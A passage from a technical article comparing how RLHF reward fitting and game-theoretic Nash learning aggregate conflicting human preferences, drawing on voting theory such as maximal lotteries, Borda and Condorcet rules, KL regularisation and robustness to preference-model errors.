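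The other requirement, composition-consistency, is about clones. Two responses are clones if everyone ranks them next to each other, so that nobody places a third response between them. They need not be identical, and people may disagree about which of them is better. Suppose that someone adds C′, a rewording of C, to the twelve people's options, and everyone ranks it directly above or below C. Composition-consistency has two consequences:

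- A and B keep their probabilities of 1/6 and 1/2, so C and C′ share the remaining 1/3. This part of the requirement is called cloning-consistency.
- C and C′ divide that 1/3 as the rule would divide the whole probability if they were the only two options. If seven of the twelve people prefer C to C′, a maximal lottery gives C the full 1/3 and C′ nothing.

In the example of a four-way cycle, responses 3 and 4 are clones of this kind because they are next to each other in all three rankings (1243, 2341 and 3412). Two of the three people prefer response 3 to response 4, so response 3 gets the pair's entire share.

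Clones matter for text because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Under a rule without cloning-consistency, an answer could gain or lose probability just because it had more wordings. With maximal lotteries, extra wordings do not affect the probabilities of other answers, as long as everyone ranks the wordings next to each other. If some people rank a different answer between two wordings, the wordings are not clones, and adding one of them can change the whole lottery.

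Random dictatorship, another well-known probabilistic rule, picks one person at random and gives that person's favourite response. It satisfies population-consistency and cloning-consistency but not composition-consistency. Suppose half the people rank A first, then B′, then B, and the other half rank B first, then B′, then A. Random dictatorship gives A and B half each and B′ nothing, because it ignores how A's supporters rank the clones B and B′. If B and B′ were the only options, the rule would give each of them half, so composition-consistency would require each clone to get a quarter when A is included.

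Random dictatorship can also fail to choose a response that a majority ranks first. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) describes five people, three of whom rank the same response first. Random dictatorship chooses that response with probability 3/5, while a maximal lottery always chooses it. Which is better depends partly on what the group owes the other two.

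The result depends on randomness, because Brandl and Brandt show that no rule that only names a set of winning responses can satisfy both population-consistency and cloning-consistency. Brandl and colleagues also see their theorem as one way to settle an eighteenth-century dispute between Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, whose rule adds up points for each position in the rankings. Maximal lotteries satisfy both population-consistency, a defining property of Borda's rule, and Condorcet's principle that a response that beats all others should win.

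### What the characterisation assumes

The original theorem describes a population only by the fraction of people who hold each ranking. In their 2026 paper, Brandl and Brandt prove it for a finite number of voters, which makes it easier to compare with other results in voting theory. They also allow probabilities to be any real numbers, whereas the original required fractions. The rule may select several lotteries, but any blend of selected lotteries must be selected too. The other background conditions are:

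- **Homogeneity:** copying the whole electorate any number of times does not change the outcome.
- **Faithfulness:** with one voter and two responses, the rule does not select only the lottery that always gives the response the voter likes less.
- **Continuity:** if a lottery is the only one selected whenever a small group joins any number of copies of a large group, the rule also selects it for the large group alone.
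- **Resolvability:** when the rule selects several lotteries, adding some single voter leaves just one.

These conditions are weak, but some of them are necessary. A rule that reverses every ranking before finding the maximal lotteries satisfies all of them except faithfulness. A rule that always selects every lottery satisfies all of them except resolvability. Brandl and Brandt do not know whether the theorem holds without homogeneity.

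The continuity condition has to allow for the jump described earlier. When A and C tie exactly, the rule selects the even split, the certain choice of A, and every lottery between them, so the limit from either side is among the selected lotteries. A stricter condition requiring the probabilities to change smoothly would rule out maximal lotteries.

The theorem also assumes an infinite supply of possible responses, although each decision involves only finitely many. If the supply is finite and contains at least five responses, Brandl and Brandt can construct a different rule that meets the same conditions but sometimes selects additional lotteries. The limitation is modest because they also show that any lottery such a rule selects must be approximately maximal.

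### Objections to the rule

These requirements lead to some odd behaviour. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) shows that adding a response can help one that was losing. Suppose two of three voters prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. Adding a response C that loses to B and beats A, both by two to one, makes the lottery give each response a probability of 1/3. B's probability therefore rises from 0 to 1/3, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Cloning-consistency does not prevent this, because C is not a clone of either response.

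A response can also benefit when one of its supporters ranks it lower. Suppose that one of the five people who rank the responses CAB reports ACB instead. C now beats A by eight to four, and the other two margins stay the same. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 to 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. By moving C down, this person has made their favourite, C, more likely and their last choice, B, less likely.

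Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. Brandl and colleagues note, citing a corollary of a 1977 theorem by Allan Gibbard, that random dictatorships are the only probabilistic rules that never reward misreporting and never give a response that everyone likes less than some other. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker found in simulations that voters could rarely manipulate maximal lotteries. But they also proved that the versions that use the size of majorities are among the most manipulable. Those versions are also the only Pareto efficient ones, meaning that no other lottery would be better for some people and worse for none.

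Metric distortion is a different standard, which places people and responses in a space where people prefer closer responses. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the expected total distance from people to the response it selects and the smallest total distance any response could achieve. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* reports that a maximal lottery guarantees a distortion of at most 3, the same as a Condorcet winner. It also notes that earlier rules achieved less than 3 by mixing maximal lotteries, or approximations to them, with another rule. The exact equilibrium proportions are therefore a good starting point on this measure, but not the best available choice.

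### How many responses the lottery uses

The lottery usually gives positive probability to only a few responses when there are a few dozen or fewer to choose from. In the simulations with Stricker, the average number with positive probability was below four for up to 21 responses, under reasonable assumptions about voters, and often there was only one. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite a 2014 study by Brandt and Seedig that also found an average below four, for up to 30 responses and under several models of how preferences vary.

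More detailed figures come from Brandt, in *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, a set of lecture slides. The table gives the percentage of lotteries that include one, three, or at least five responses:

| Responses | Voters | One | Three | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 80.3 | 19.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 501 | 75.2 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 5 | 57.7 | 36.8 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 501 | 48.3 | 43.9 | 7.8 |
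| 21 | 5 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 15.4 |
| 21 | 501 | 30.9 | 47.8 | 21.3 |

All the electorates have an odd number of voters, so no lottery mixes exactly two or four responses. Adding responses matters much more than adding voters. With 21 responses and 501 voters, more than two thirds of the lotteries mix responses, but nearly four fifths include three or fewer, and only 3 per cent include seven or more.

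A mixed equilibrium can include only a few of the available responses. In the simulations with 21 responses, it usually includes at most three. The number included grows with the number of responses in the table. A language model could choose among thousands of possible texts, which is far outside the range of these simulations, so they do not show how many responses an equilibrium would include in that case.

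## What happens if a reward is maximised instead, and what does regularisation add?

A model that maximises a reward without any penalty always gives the highest-scoring response, even when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues draw this contrast when they describe Nash learning as preserving minority preferences "without explicit regularization". RLHF needs an extra term in its objective to make the model vary its answers, whereas the majority game can produce a mixture without one. In practice, developers add a penalty to both methods, which changes the output of each.

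### What a single score can represent

Liu and colleagues say that a reward r captures the group's preferences if r(y) is higher than r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. This is a weak requirement, because the scores do not have to reflect the size of the majority. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

A cycle rules out such a reward, as in the three-group example. If there is no cycle, there is a Condorcet winner, which can get the highest score. The remaining responses have no cycle either, so one of them beats the rest and gets the second-highest score. Repeating this gives every response a score.

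A lottery π earns an expected reward of Σ π(y) r(y). This is a weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the highest score, and it reaches that score only if all the probability is on top-scoring responses. If the scores are distinct, the best strategy is a single response. If several responses tie for the top score, any mixture of them is equally good. In the three-group cycle, fitting gives all three responses the same score, so the even lottery maximises expected reward, but so does any fixed answer.

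### Which response gets the highest score

Developers usually fit Bradley–Terry scores whether or not people's preferences follow that model. Halpern and colleagues explain which response comes out on top. Suppose that the pairwise shares are known exactly, that each response can have any score, and that annotators compare pairs sampled uniformly. Fitting the model means choosing the scores to minimise

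L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic curve. At the minimum, a small change to any one score makes no difference to L. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z),

with both sums over all responses z. The left side is the total share that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right side is the total share that y actually receives. The right side is y's Borda score, up to a constant and a choice of units. When people rank the responses, it is equivalent to giving y one point each time someone ranks it above another response.

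Replacing r(y) on the left with a number t gives a sum that increases with t and is the same function of t for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score, and vice versa. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

The response with the highest Borda score need not be the Condorcet winner. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two people hold the ranking 123 and three hold 312. Response 3 beats each of the others by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But response 1 has the highest Borda score, 7, because it gets two points from each of the first two people and one from each of the other three. Response 3 gets 6 and response 2 gets 2. RLHF without a penalty would therefore always give response 1. The fitted scores predict that about 58 per cent of people prefer response 1 to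 response 3, but only 40 per cent do.

Response 1 gains its lead by beating response 2 unanimously, so the result depends on how often annotators see response 2. In the general version of the theorem, a response's Borda score is its average share against candidates drawn from some distribution. Here response 1 outscores response 3 only if response 2 makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Below a fifth, response 3 scores higher, although nobody's preferences have changed. The majority game uses the shares themselves, so the sampling frequencies do not affect its equilibrium if the preference model estimates every share correctly.

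Unlike maximal lotteries, Bradley–Terry fitting is also not protected against clones. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding reworded versions of one answer can change the scores of other answers.

Some developers replace the annotators' judgements on each pair with the majority verdict before they fit the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the implied voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's. A Condorcet winner has the most pairwise wins, so this method would choose response 3 in the example. It still gives a fixed answer whenever one response has the most wins, and it discards the size of each majority.

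The same difference appears when there is no Condorcet winner. Of the twelve people from earlier, three rank ABC, four BCA and five CAB, so the Borda scores of A, B and C are 11, 11 and 14. A reward-maximising model would always give C, although seven of the twelve prefer B to C and the equilibrium lottery gives B most often.

Liu and colleagues see the example with five people as a failure of RLHF, because it misses the Condorcet winner, response 3. But response 1, which RLHF chooses, is arguably better for the minority. It is the first choice of two people and the second choice of the other three, while response 3 is the first choice of three people and the last choice of the other two. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring responses that many people find acceptable over those with narrower but stronger support, and note the common criticism that this rewards blandness.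 RLHF and a method that picks the Condorcet winner each give a single response here, so neither preserves the division of opinion.

### When the two methods agree

Liu and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning choose the same single response if the pairwise shares follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are no ties. Under these conditions, a majority prefers whichever response has the higher score, so the top-scoring response beats all the others. Nash learning selects this response because it is the Condorcet winner. RLHF selects it too, because fitting recovers the true scores up to a constant, given enough data. Nash learning therefore adds no variety when the assumptions of standard reward fitting hold.

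The methods can also agree when the model is wrong. In the earlier example of a cycle among responses 1, 2 and 3 with response 4 beating them all, no reward captures every majority. Response 4 still has the highest average share, so both methods choose it. A score has to get only the top response right for this purpose. Liu and colleagues distinguish four cases, assuming no ties and no penalty:

| Majority preferences | Reward maximisation | Nash learning |
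|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model holds | The Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
| No cycle, but the model fails | Top fitted score, which may not be the winner | The Condorcet winner |
| A cycle and a winner | Top fitted score, which may not be the winner | The Condorcet winner |
| No winner | Top fitted score | A mixture of at least three responses |

Nash learning has an advantage in variety only in the last row, and only if the fitted scores have a single maximum.

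### What a penalty does to each method

Regularisation usually means a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the model from which this stage of training started. If μ(y) is the probability that the reference model gives y, the penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. It is infinite if π can produce a response that the reference model never produces. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty.

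With this penalty, RLHF maximises Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π ‖ μ). The solution is

π(y) = μ(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, call the right-hand side π*(y). The objective then equals τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π = π*.

In Nash learning, each player pays the penalty, so the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ).

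The first player cannot change the last term, so against a fixed opponent the player's problem is the same as in RLHF, with P(y ≻ π′) as the reward. The best reply therefore gives each y a probability proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ).

The penalty makes each player's best reply unique, so the game has only one equilibrium. Swapping the players' strategies would give another equilibrium unless they were equal, so both players use the same strategy π, which satisfies

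π(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

Because π appears on both sides, this is not an explicit solution. But the exponential is always positive, so every response that the reference model can produce has some probability, even when there is a Condorcet winner. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio of two responses' probabilities can be at most e^(1/τ) times their ratio in the reference model. This factor is about 2.7 for τ = 1 and about 22,000 for τ = 0.1.

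Liu and colleagues note that practical Nash learning includes these penalties, typically with a small τ, and they analyse the limit as τ approaches zero. If the original game has only one equilibrium lottery and the reference model can produce every response, the penalised equilibrium approaches that lottery. How small τ has to be for the two to be close depends on the majorities. With the twelve people, τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.21, 0.35 and 0.44. The most likely response is therefore C, whereas without the penalty it was B.

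### A population split 60 to 40

Suppose there are only two responses, 60 per cent of people prefer the first, and the reference model gives each with probability 1/2. Response 1 is the Condorcet winner. If the equilibrium gives it with probability p, its share against the equilibrium is 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p), and response 2's share is 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p). The difference is 0.1 whatever p is, so

p/(1 − p) = e^(0.1/τ).

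For RLHF, the Bradley–Terry scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The corresponding ratio is (0.6/0.4)^(1/τ). The table gives the probability of response 1 under each method:

| τ | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

The same τ is effectively a stronger penalty in Nash learning, because shares differ by less than the corresponding scores. With little or no penalty, both methods almost eliminate the response that 40 per cent of people prefer. In Nash learning, the effect of τ depends on its size relative to the majority. If the split were 51 to 49, the winner would get a probability of only 0.73 even at τ = 0.01.

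The row for τ = 1 illustrates preference matching, the requirement that the output probabilities equal a target distribution reflecting how preferences are divided. With two responses, the natural target is the split itself. RLHF matches any split between two responses when τ = 1, the reference is uniform and the scores are correct. Nash learning has no such setting. If a share s of people prefer response 1, it matches the split only when

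τ = (s − 1/2) / log(s/(1 − s)).

This gives about 0.25 for a 60/40 split and 0.18 for a 90/10 split, so no single τ matches both. A smooth change to the payoffs cannot guarantee a match in general either. The errors can be small, though. At τ = 0.2, the majority response gets 0.62 for the 60/40 split and 0.88 for the 90/10 split. A developer who can tolerate errors of a few percentage points might find this acceptable, but for a 99/1 split the same τ gives the majority response only 0.92.

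The choice of a uniform reference matters more. If the reference model gives response 1 only a tenth of the time, RLHF at τ = 1 gives it with probability 0.14, so the response that most people prefer rarely appears. If the reference gives it nine tenths of the time, the probability rises to 0.93. Nash learning at τ = 0.25 gives almost the same two probabilities. The penalty keeps both responses possible, but it also pulls their probabilities towards those of a reference model that may be unrelated to these people's preferences.

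### Preference collapse

Jiancong Xiao and colleagues made this distortion their main objection to RLHF in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They call an extreme form of it preference collapse, in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. If the reference model always gives one of two responses and never the other, the trained model does the same, whatever the rewards are. Replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance does not help, because they also depend on the reference model.

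This diagnosis differs from that of Liu and colleagues, who cite the paper for the claim that RLHF can collapse "unless regularized". Xiao co-wrote both papers. The two explanations apply at different values of τ. As τ approaches zero, the reward dominates and the model concentrates on the top-scoring response. At larger values of τ, the reward has less influence and an uneven reference model can suppress a response that many people prefer. Adding a penalty therefore protects minority preferences only if the reference model already gives them enough probability.

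To see how uneven real reference models are, Xiao and colleagues used two small open language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The reference model's relative probability for one of the two was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predicted shares were much more evenly spread.

They suggest that differences in length may be part of the cause, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of about 1/5, a response that is ten tokens longer is roughly ten million times less likely. This also limits what we can infer about minority opinions from the comparison. The shorter text might express the same view as the longer one, and a view that people can word in many ways may be common even if each wording is extremely rare.

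### The matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues looked for a regulariser that would make the output match the preferences in the reward model. For more than two responses, their target is

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(z)),

with the sum over all responses z. If preferences follow the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to longer lists, called the Plackett–Luce model, this is the share of people whose favourite is y. They want this only for prompts that ask for opinions or preferences, not those with a single correct answer.

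Suppose the objective is Σ π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))], where R is an unknown function of a response's probability. At the best strategy, a small transfer of probability between two responses makes no difference, so r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y)R′(π(y)) must be the same for every y. The target requires r(y) to equal log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

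R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not affect the best strategy. The remaining term, averaged over responses, is the entropy −Σ π(y) log π(y), a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The objective is therefore the expected reward plus the entropy, with no adjustable weight on either. This is equivalent to RLHF with τ = 1 and a uniform reference, which is why that combination matched the 60/40 split.

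The trained model's probabilities match those implied by the reward model, so any error in the reward scores carries over. In the example with the rankings 123 and 312, the Bradley–Terry fit gives probabilities of about 0.51, 0.11 and 0.38 for responses 1, 2 and 3, although 60 per cent of people rank response 3 first and nobody ranks response 2 first. Matching also requires a model that can represent any distribution and training that reaches the exact optimum.

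The regulariser worked badly when applied directly to text. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the entropy term encourages a model to spread its probability over them. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is usually lower for more natural text, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore introduced a conditional version, which uses the entropy term only for responses whose probability under the reference model is at least a threshold α, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A hundred-token response would almost never have a probability as high as 0.1, so the experiments presumably applied the rule token by token.

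The experiments used a public dataset of human comparisons with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. A fifth of the data went to initial fine-tuning, two fifths to the reward model and two fifths to reinforcement learning. For each test prompt, the team generated two responses. They then measured the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, between the trained model's relative probabilities for the two responses and the shares predicted by the reward model.

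The abstract reports improvements of 29 to 41 per cent on this measure. The 29 per cent comes from Llama-2-7B with τ = 1, where the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57, and the 41 per cent from OPT-1.3B with τ = 0.1, where it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The theory requires τ = 1, and at that setting OPT-1.3B's best improvement was about 24 per cent. For other values the team divided the rewards by τ, which changed the target as well as the training. The match improved in all these results but remained far from perfect.

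Although the conditional method is based on adding entropy, its output was less varied by the team's own measure, with lower entropy than standard RLHF for both models at every setting tested. For Llama-2-7B with τ = 1 and α = 0.3, its entropy was 0.79 compared with 1.05, and its average response was more than twice as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on responses that were already likely. The result shows that matching a reward model's relative preferences between pairs of texts is different from producing a wider range of texts. The measure also used the reward model's predictions, so it did not test whether people with minority views found their preferences better represented.

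The work has since appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania's biostatistics department (DBEI). Later theoretical work by Halpern and colleagues supports the concern about the reference model. They show that, at the exact optimum of penalised RLHF, Borda scores determine which responses gain most relative to the reference model, not which are most likely overall. A response with the highest Borda score can therefore still be rare if the reference model seldom gives it.

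## Does the result survive a different payoff or an imperfect preference model?

Many payoffs other than the pairwise share also produce a single response when there is a Condorcet winner and a mixture when there is none, but they usually change the proportions in the mixture. A small error about a close contest can create or remove a winner. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by the five researchers behind the original theorem for language models, studies a general version of the game. If a share t of people prefer the first player's response to the opponent's, the first player receives Ψ(t) and the opponent loses the same amount. Ψ can be any function from shares to numbers, and the majority game is the case Ψ(t) = t.

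A different payoff can put the two players in unequal positions. Suppose that Ψ(t) = t², so a tie gives the first player 0.25. Winning with a share of 0.6 gives the first player 0.36, which is 0.11 more than a tie, while losing with a share of 0.4 gives 0.16, which is only 0.09 less. The opponent loses 0.11 from a loss and gains 0.09 from a win. The game is symmetric only if a win raises a player's payoff by exactly as much as a loss of the same size lowers it. When it isn't symmetric, Shi and colleagues look only at the first player's equilibrium strategy, which represents the trained model, and call it the Nash solution.

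### Conditions on the payoff

Assuming no ties between different responses, Shi and colleagues find the exact condition for each of three properties:

| Property of the solution | Condition on Ψ | Assumes Ψ is continuous at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always selects a Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 | No |
| Also mixes whenever there is no winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 | Yes |
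| Stays within the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 | Yes |

For the game to select a Condorcet winner, the payoff for a win must be at least as high as for a tie, and the payoff for a loss must be lower than for a tie. A first player who always gives the winner then receives at least Ψ(1/2), the payoff for a tie. A first player who sometimes gives another response receives less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent who always gives the winner. Ψ doesn't have to increase with t, so a narrow win could have a higher payoff than a landslide.

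To guarantee mixing as well, a win must raise the payoff above Ψ(1/2) by at least as much as a loss of the same size lowers it below Ψ(1/2). Suppose there is no Condorcet winner but the solution is a single response. Some other response beats it, so the opponent can hold the first player below Ψ(1/2). But the first player could copy the opponent's lottery. Every win would then be as likely as the corresponding loss, so the average payoff would be at least Ψ(1/2), which is a contradiction.

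This condition is stricter than the one for selecting a Condorcet winner. Because a loss has a lower payoff than a tie, every win must have a higher payoff than a tie. The capped payoff Ψ(t) = min(t, 1/2), which gives wins and ties the same value, always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists but does not always produce a mixed strategy when there is none.

The condition for staying within the Smith set makes the game symmetric again. The log-odds payoff log(t/(1 − t)) meets this condition, at least when no comparison is unanimous. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this payoff equals r(y) − r(y′), so the same response is best whatever the opponent chooses, and the game reduces to maximising the reward. Shi and colleagues therefore see the game with this payoff as a natural extension of RLHF to preferences that no reward function can represent.

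According to Brandl and colleagues, Fishburn's 1984 paper already allowed symmetric payoffs of this kind, namely any odd function of the majority margin (g(−m) = −g(m)). If a tie has payoff 0, the equation in the last row of the table is the same condition. Shi and colleagues add a proof that no other payoff continuous at 1/2 always keeps the solution within the Smith set.

### How a response that loses every contest can be the solution

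Shi and colleagues use a game with four responses to prove that the mixing condition is necessary. Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle in which each beats the next with a share of t₁, and each of them beats response 4 with a share of t₂, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Take t₁ = 2/3 and t₂ = 0.51. People with consistent rankings can produce these shares. Start with the three equal groups who rank the first three responses 123, 231 and 312, and let 49 per cent of each group put response 4 first while the other 51 per cent put it last. The capped payoff gives the first player:

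| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **4** | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Always giving response 4 guarantees a payoff of 0.49. If the opponent mixes evenly over the other three responses, each of those three gives the first player only 0.44. The only solution is therefore response 4, even though it loses to each of the other three. The payoff log t, a more natural choice in machine learning, leads to the same solution. Response 4 then guarantees −0.713, while each of the other three gives −0.732 against the even mixture.

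Both payoffs penalize losses more than they reward wins, so the first player prefers a response that always loses narrowly over a cycle of responses with large wins and losses. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the penalty for losing narrowly shrinks to almost nothing as t₂ approaches 1/2. Any payoff that violates the mixing condition at t₁ then leads to a single response.

The proof lets t₁ take any value above 1/2, but people with consistent rankings cannot produce an equal three-way cycle with shares above 2/3. For such populations, this game shows that the condition is necessary only for shares between 1/3 and 2/3. The condition is still sufficient for every population.

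A payoff can also favour wins too much. With Ψ(t) = t², the solution selects any Condorcet winner and mixes when there is none, but it can give probability to responses outside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues show this with two three-way cycles, where a majority prefers every response in the upper cycle to every response in the lower one. With the same shares as before, the first player receives about 0.269 on average when both players draw evenly from the same cycle, but only 0.260 when an upper response meets a lower one. The first player therefore tries to match the opponent's cycle and the opponent tries to avoid a match, so both mix the two cycles. The solution gives the lower cycle, which is outside the Smith set, a total probability of about 0.23.

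### Recording only who wins

Another possible payoff depends only on whether a response wins, ties or loses, not on the size of the majority. It jumps at 1/2, so the continuity assumption fails. Shi and colleagues show that the solution must still be mixed when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it stays within the Smith set if a win has a higher payoff than a tie. This holds even if a loss lowers the payoff more than a win raises it. A narrow loss counts the same as a heavy one, so a response that loses narrowly to everything has no advantage.

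Kreweras's version of the rule pays 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. In the earlier twelve-person example, this replaces all three margins with 1. The equilibrium equations become p_C = p_B, p_A = p_C and p_B = p_A, so A, B and C each get probability 1/3, instead of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively.

The two lotteries make different guarantees. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2024) describes the margin version as comparing the expected number of people on each side. The win-or-lose version compares how often a majority is on each side. The even lottery fails the margin standard because response C gets an average share of 5/9 against it. The margin lottery fails the win-or-lose standard because a majority prefers response A to the lottery's response half the time, and prefers the lottery's response only a third of the time.

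The win-or-lose lottery does not change when preferences shift without reversing any majority. This stability comes with a weaker guarantee on metric distortion, the worst-case ratio introduced earlier. Frank and Lederer prove an upper bound of 4 for the win-or-lose version, compared with 3 for the margin version.

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton gave the name "bipartisan set" to the responses that have positive probability in the win-or-lose equilibrium. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) notes that there is only one such equilibrium when there are no ties. The bipartisan set is often smaller than the Smith set. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) cites a result that when every contest is random, the Smith set contains all the responses while the bipartisan set contains only about half.

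The probabilities within the set need not be equal. If a second three-way cycle replaces one member of a three-way cycle, the three new members split the replaced member's probability of 1/3 and get 1/9 each, while the other two original members keep 1/3 each. This follows from composition-consistency, which *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (2021) uses to work out longer chains of nested cycles.

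Margins can also change which responses have positive probability. In the earlier four-way cycle with equal majorities, responses 1, 2 and 3 each had probability one third, and response 4 had probability zero. Suppose every winner stays the same, but 2 beats 3 with a share of 0.7, 3 beats 1 and 4 with 0.55, and the other winning shares are 0.6. The bipartisan set is still {1, 2, 3}, but the margin lottery now gives responses 1, 2 and 4 probability one third each.

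### What a learned preference model has to get right

Shi and colleagues treat a learned preference model, which only approximates people's preferences, as another kind of Ψ. They conclude that the solution still selects a Condorcet winner if the model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair and gives each response a score of 1/2 against itself. For example, estimating a true share of 0.6 as 0.9 would not change this result.

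A function Ψ gives the same payoff whenever the true share is the same, whereas a model's errors can differ from pair to pair. The conclusion still holds despite this difference, because its proof uses only the winner's contests. For the same reason, its conditions are stricter than necessary, since the model can misjudge any contest between two losing responses and the winner will still be the only solution.

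Staying within the Smith set also requires the model to be antisymmetric, meaning its estimates of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several models in practical use, including the one in Munos and colleagues' work, do not guarantee this. A model that reads two responses in order may favour one position. Suppose that 51 per cent of people prefer response 1 to response 2, but the model underestimates the share who prefer whichever response comes first by 0.02. It then estimates 0.49 for response 1 and 0.47 for response 2, and the solution gives response 2 a quarter of the time even though response 1 is the Condorcet winner. The model also gets the direction of the majority wrong here, because it estimates that fewer than half prefer response 1. Averaging 0.49 with the 0.53 implied by the reverse order would recover the correct share, 0.51.

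### Errors in close contests

Shi and colleagues present their result as evidence that game-theoretic training is robust. But the result assumes that the preference model gets the majorities right, and noise is most likely to reverse a majority when the contest is close. If 51 per cent of people prefer one option, a random sample of 101 people will show the wrong majority about 42 per cent of the time. With 10,001 people, this falls to about 2 per cent. The theorem does not give the probability that the estimated winner is the real one.

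A single error in the preference model can remove a Condorcet winner. In an earlier example, response 4 beat responses 1, 2 and 3 with shares of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. If the model estimates the 0.51 share as 0.49, there is no longer a winner, and the equilibrium changes from always giving response 4 to giving responses 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. An error in the other direction could just as easily create a winner where the population has none.

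Errors in the preference model affect the strategy much more than the payoff. If the model is antisymmetric and every estimate is within ε of the true share, its equilibrium lottery earns at least 1/2 − ε against any opponent under the true shares. The mistaken lottery in this example earns 0.49 against response 4. The claim about minorities is therefore more sensitive to noise than the guaranteed average share is, because it depends on whether a model's answers vary.

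A penalty for moving away from a reference model also softens the effect. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proves that the penalised equilibrium responds smoothly to small errors in the payoffs. This protection weakens as the penalty strength, τ, decreases. With two responses and a uniform reference, changing the share who prefer the first response from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers that response's probability from 0.52 to 0.48 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.001, the same change lowers it from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

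Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, use the term "fragile consensus" for an apparent optimum that depends on majorities too small to distinguish from noise. To address this, they let the opponent choose the table of shares as well as a strategy, but limit the table's total KL divergence from the estimated one over all pairs. They train the model to maximise its worst result over all the allowed tables.

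With two responses, the allowed tables form an interval of possible values for the share of people who prefer response 1. For example, the estimate might be 0.51 and the interval 0.46 to 0.56, which is about one standard error either side for a hundred judgements. Without the KL penalty on the strategies, always giving response 1 guarantees a win rate of 0.46, while giving it 60 per cent of the time guarantees 0.476. The robust method therefore mixes even though the estimated table has a Condorcet winner. This mixing reflects doubt about what the majority wants, and would occur even if everyone agreed on how to treat minorities.

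The full problem is hard to compute, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation. Their method had a better worst case than Munos and colleagues' main algorithm in every small game they tested. On a summarisation task, outside language-model judges preferred its output in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues describe these experiments as illustrations that do not verify the guarantee.

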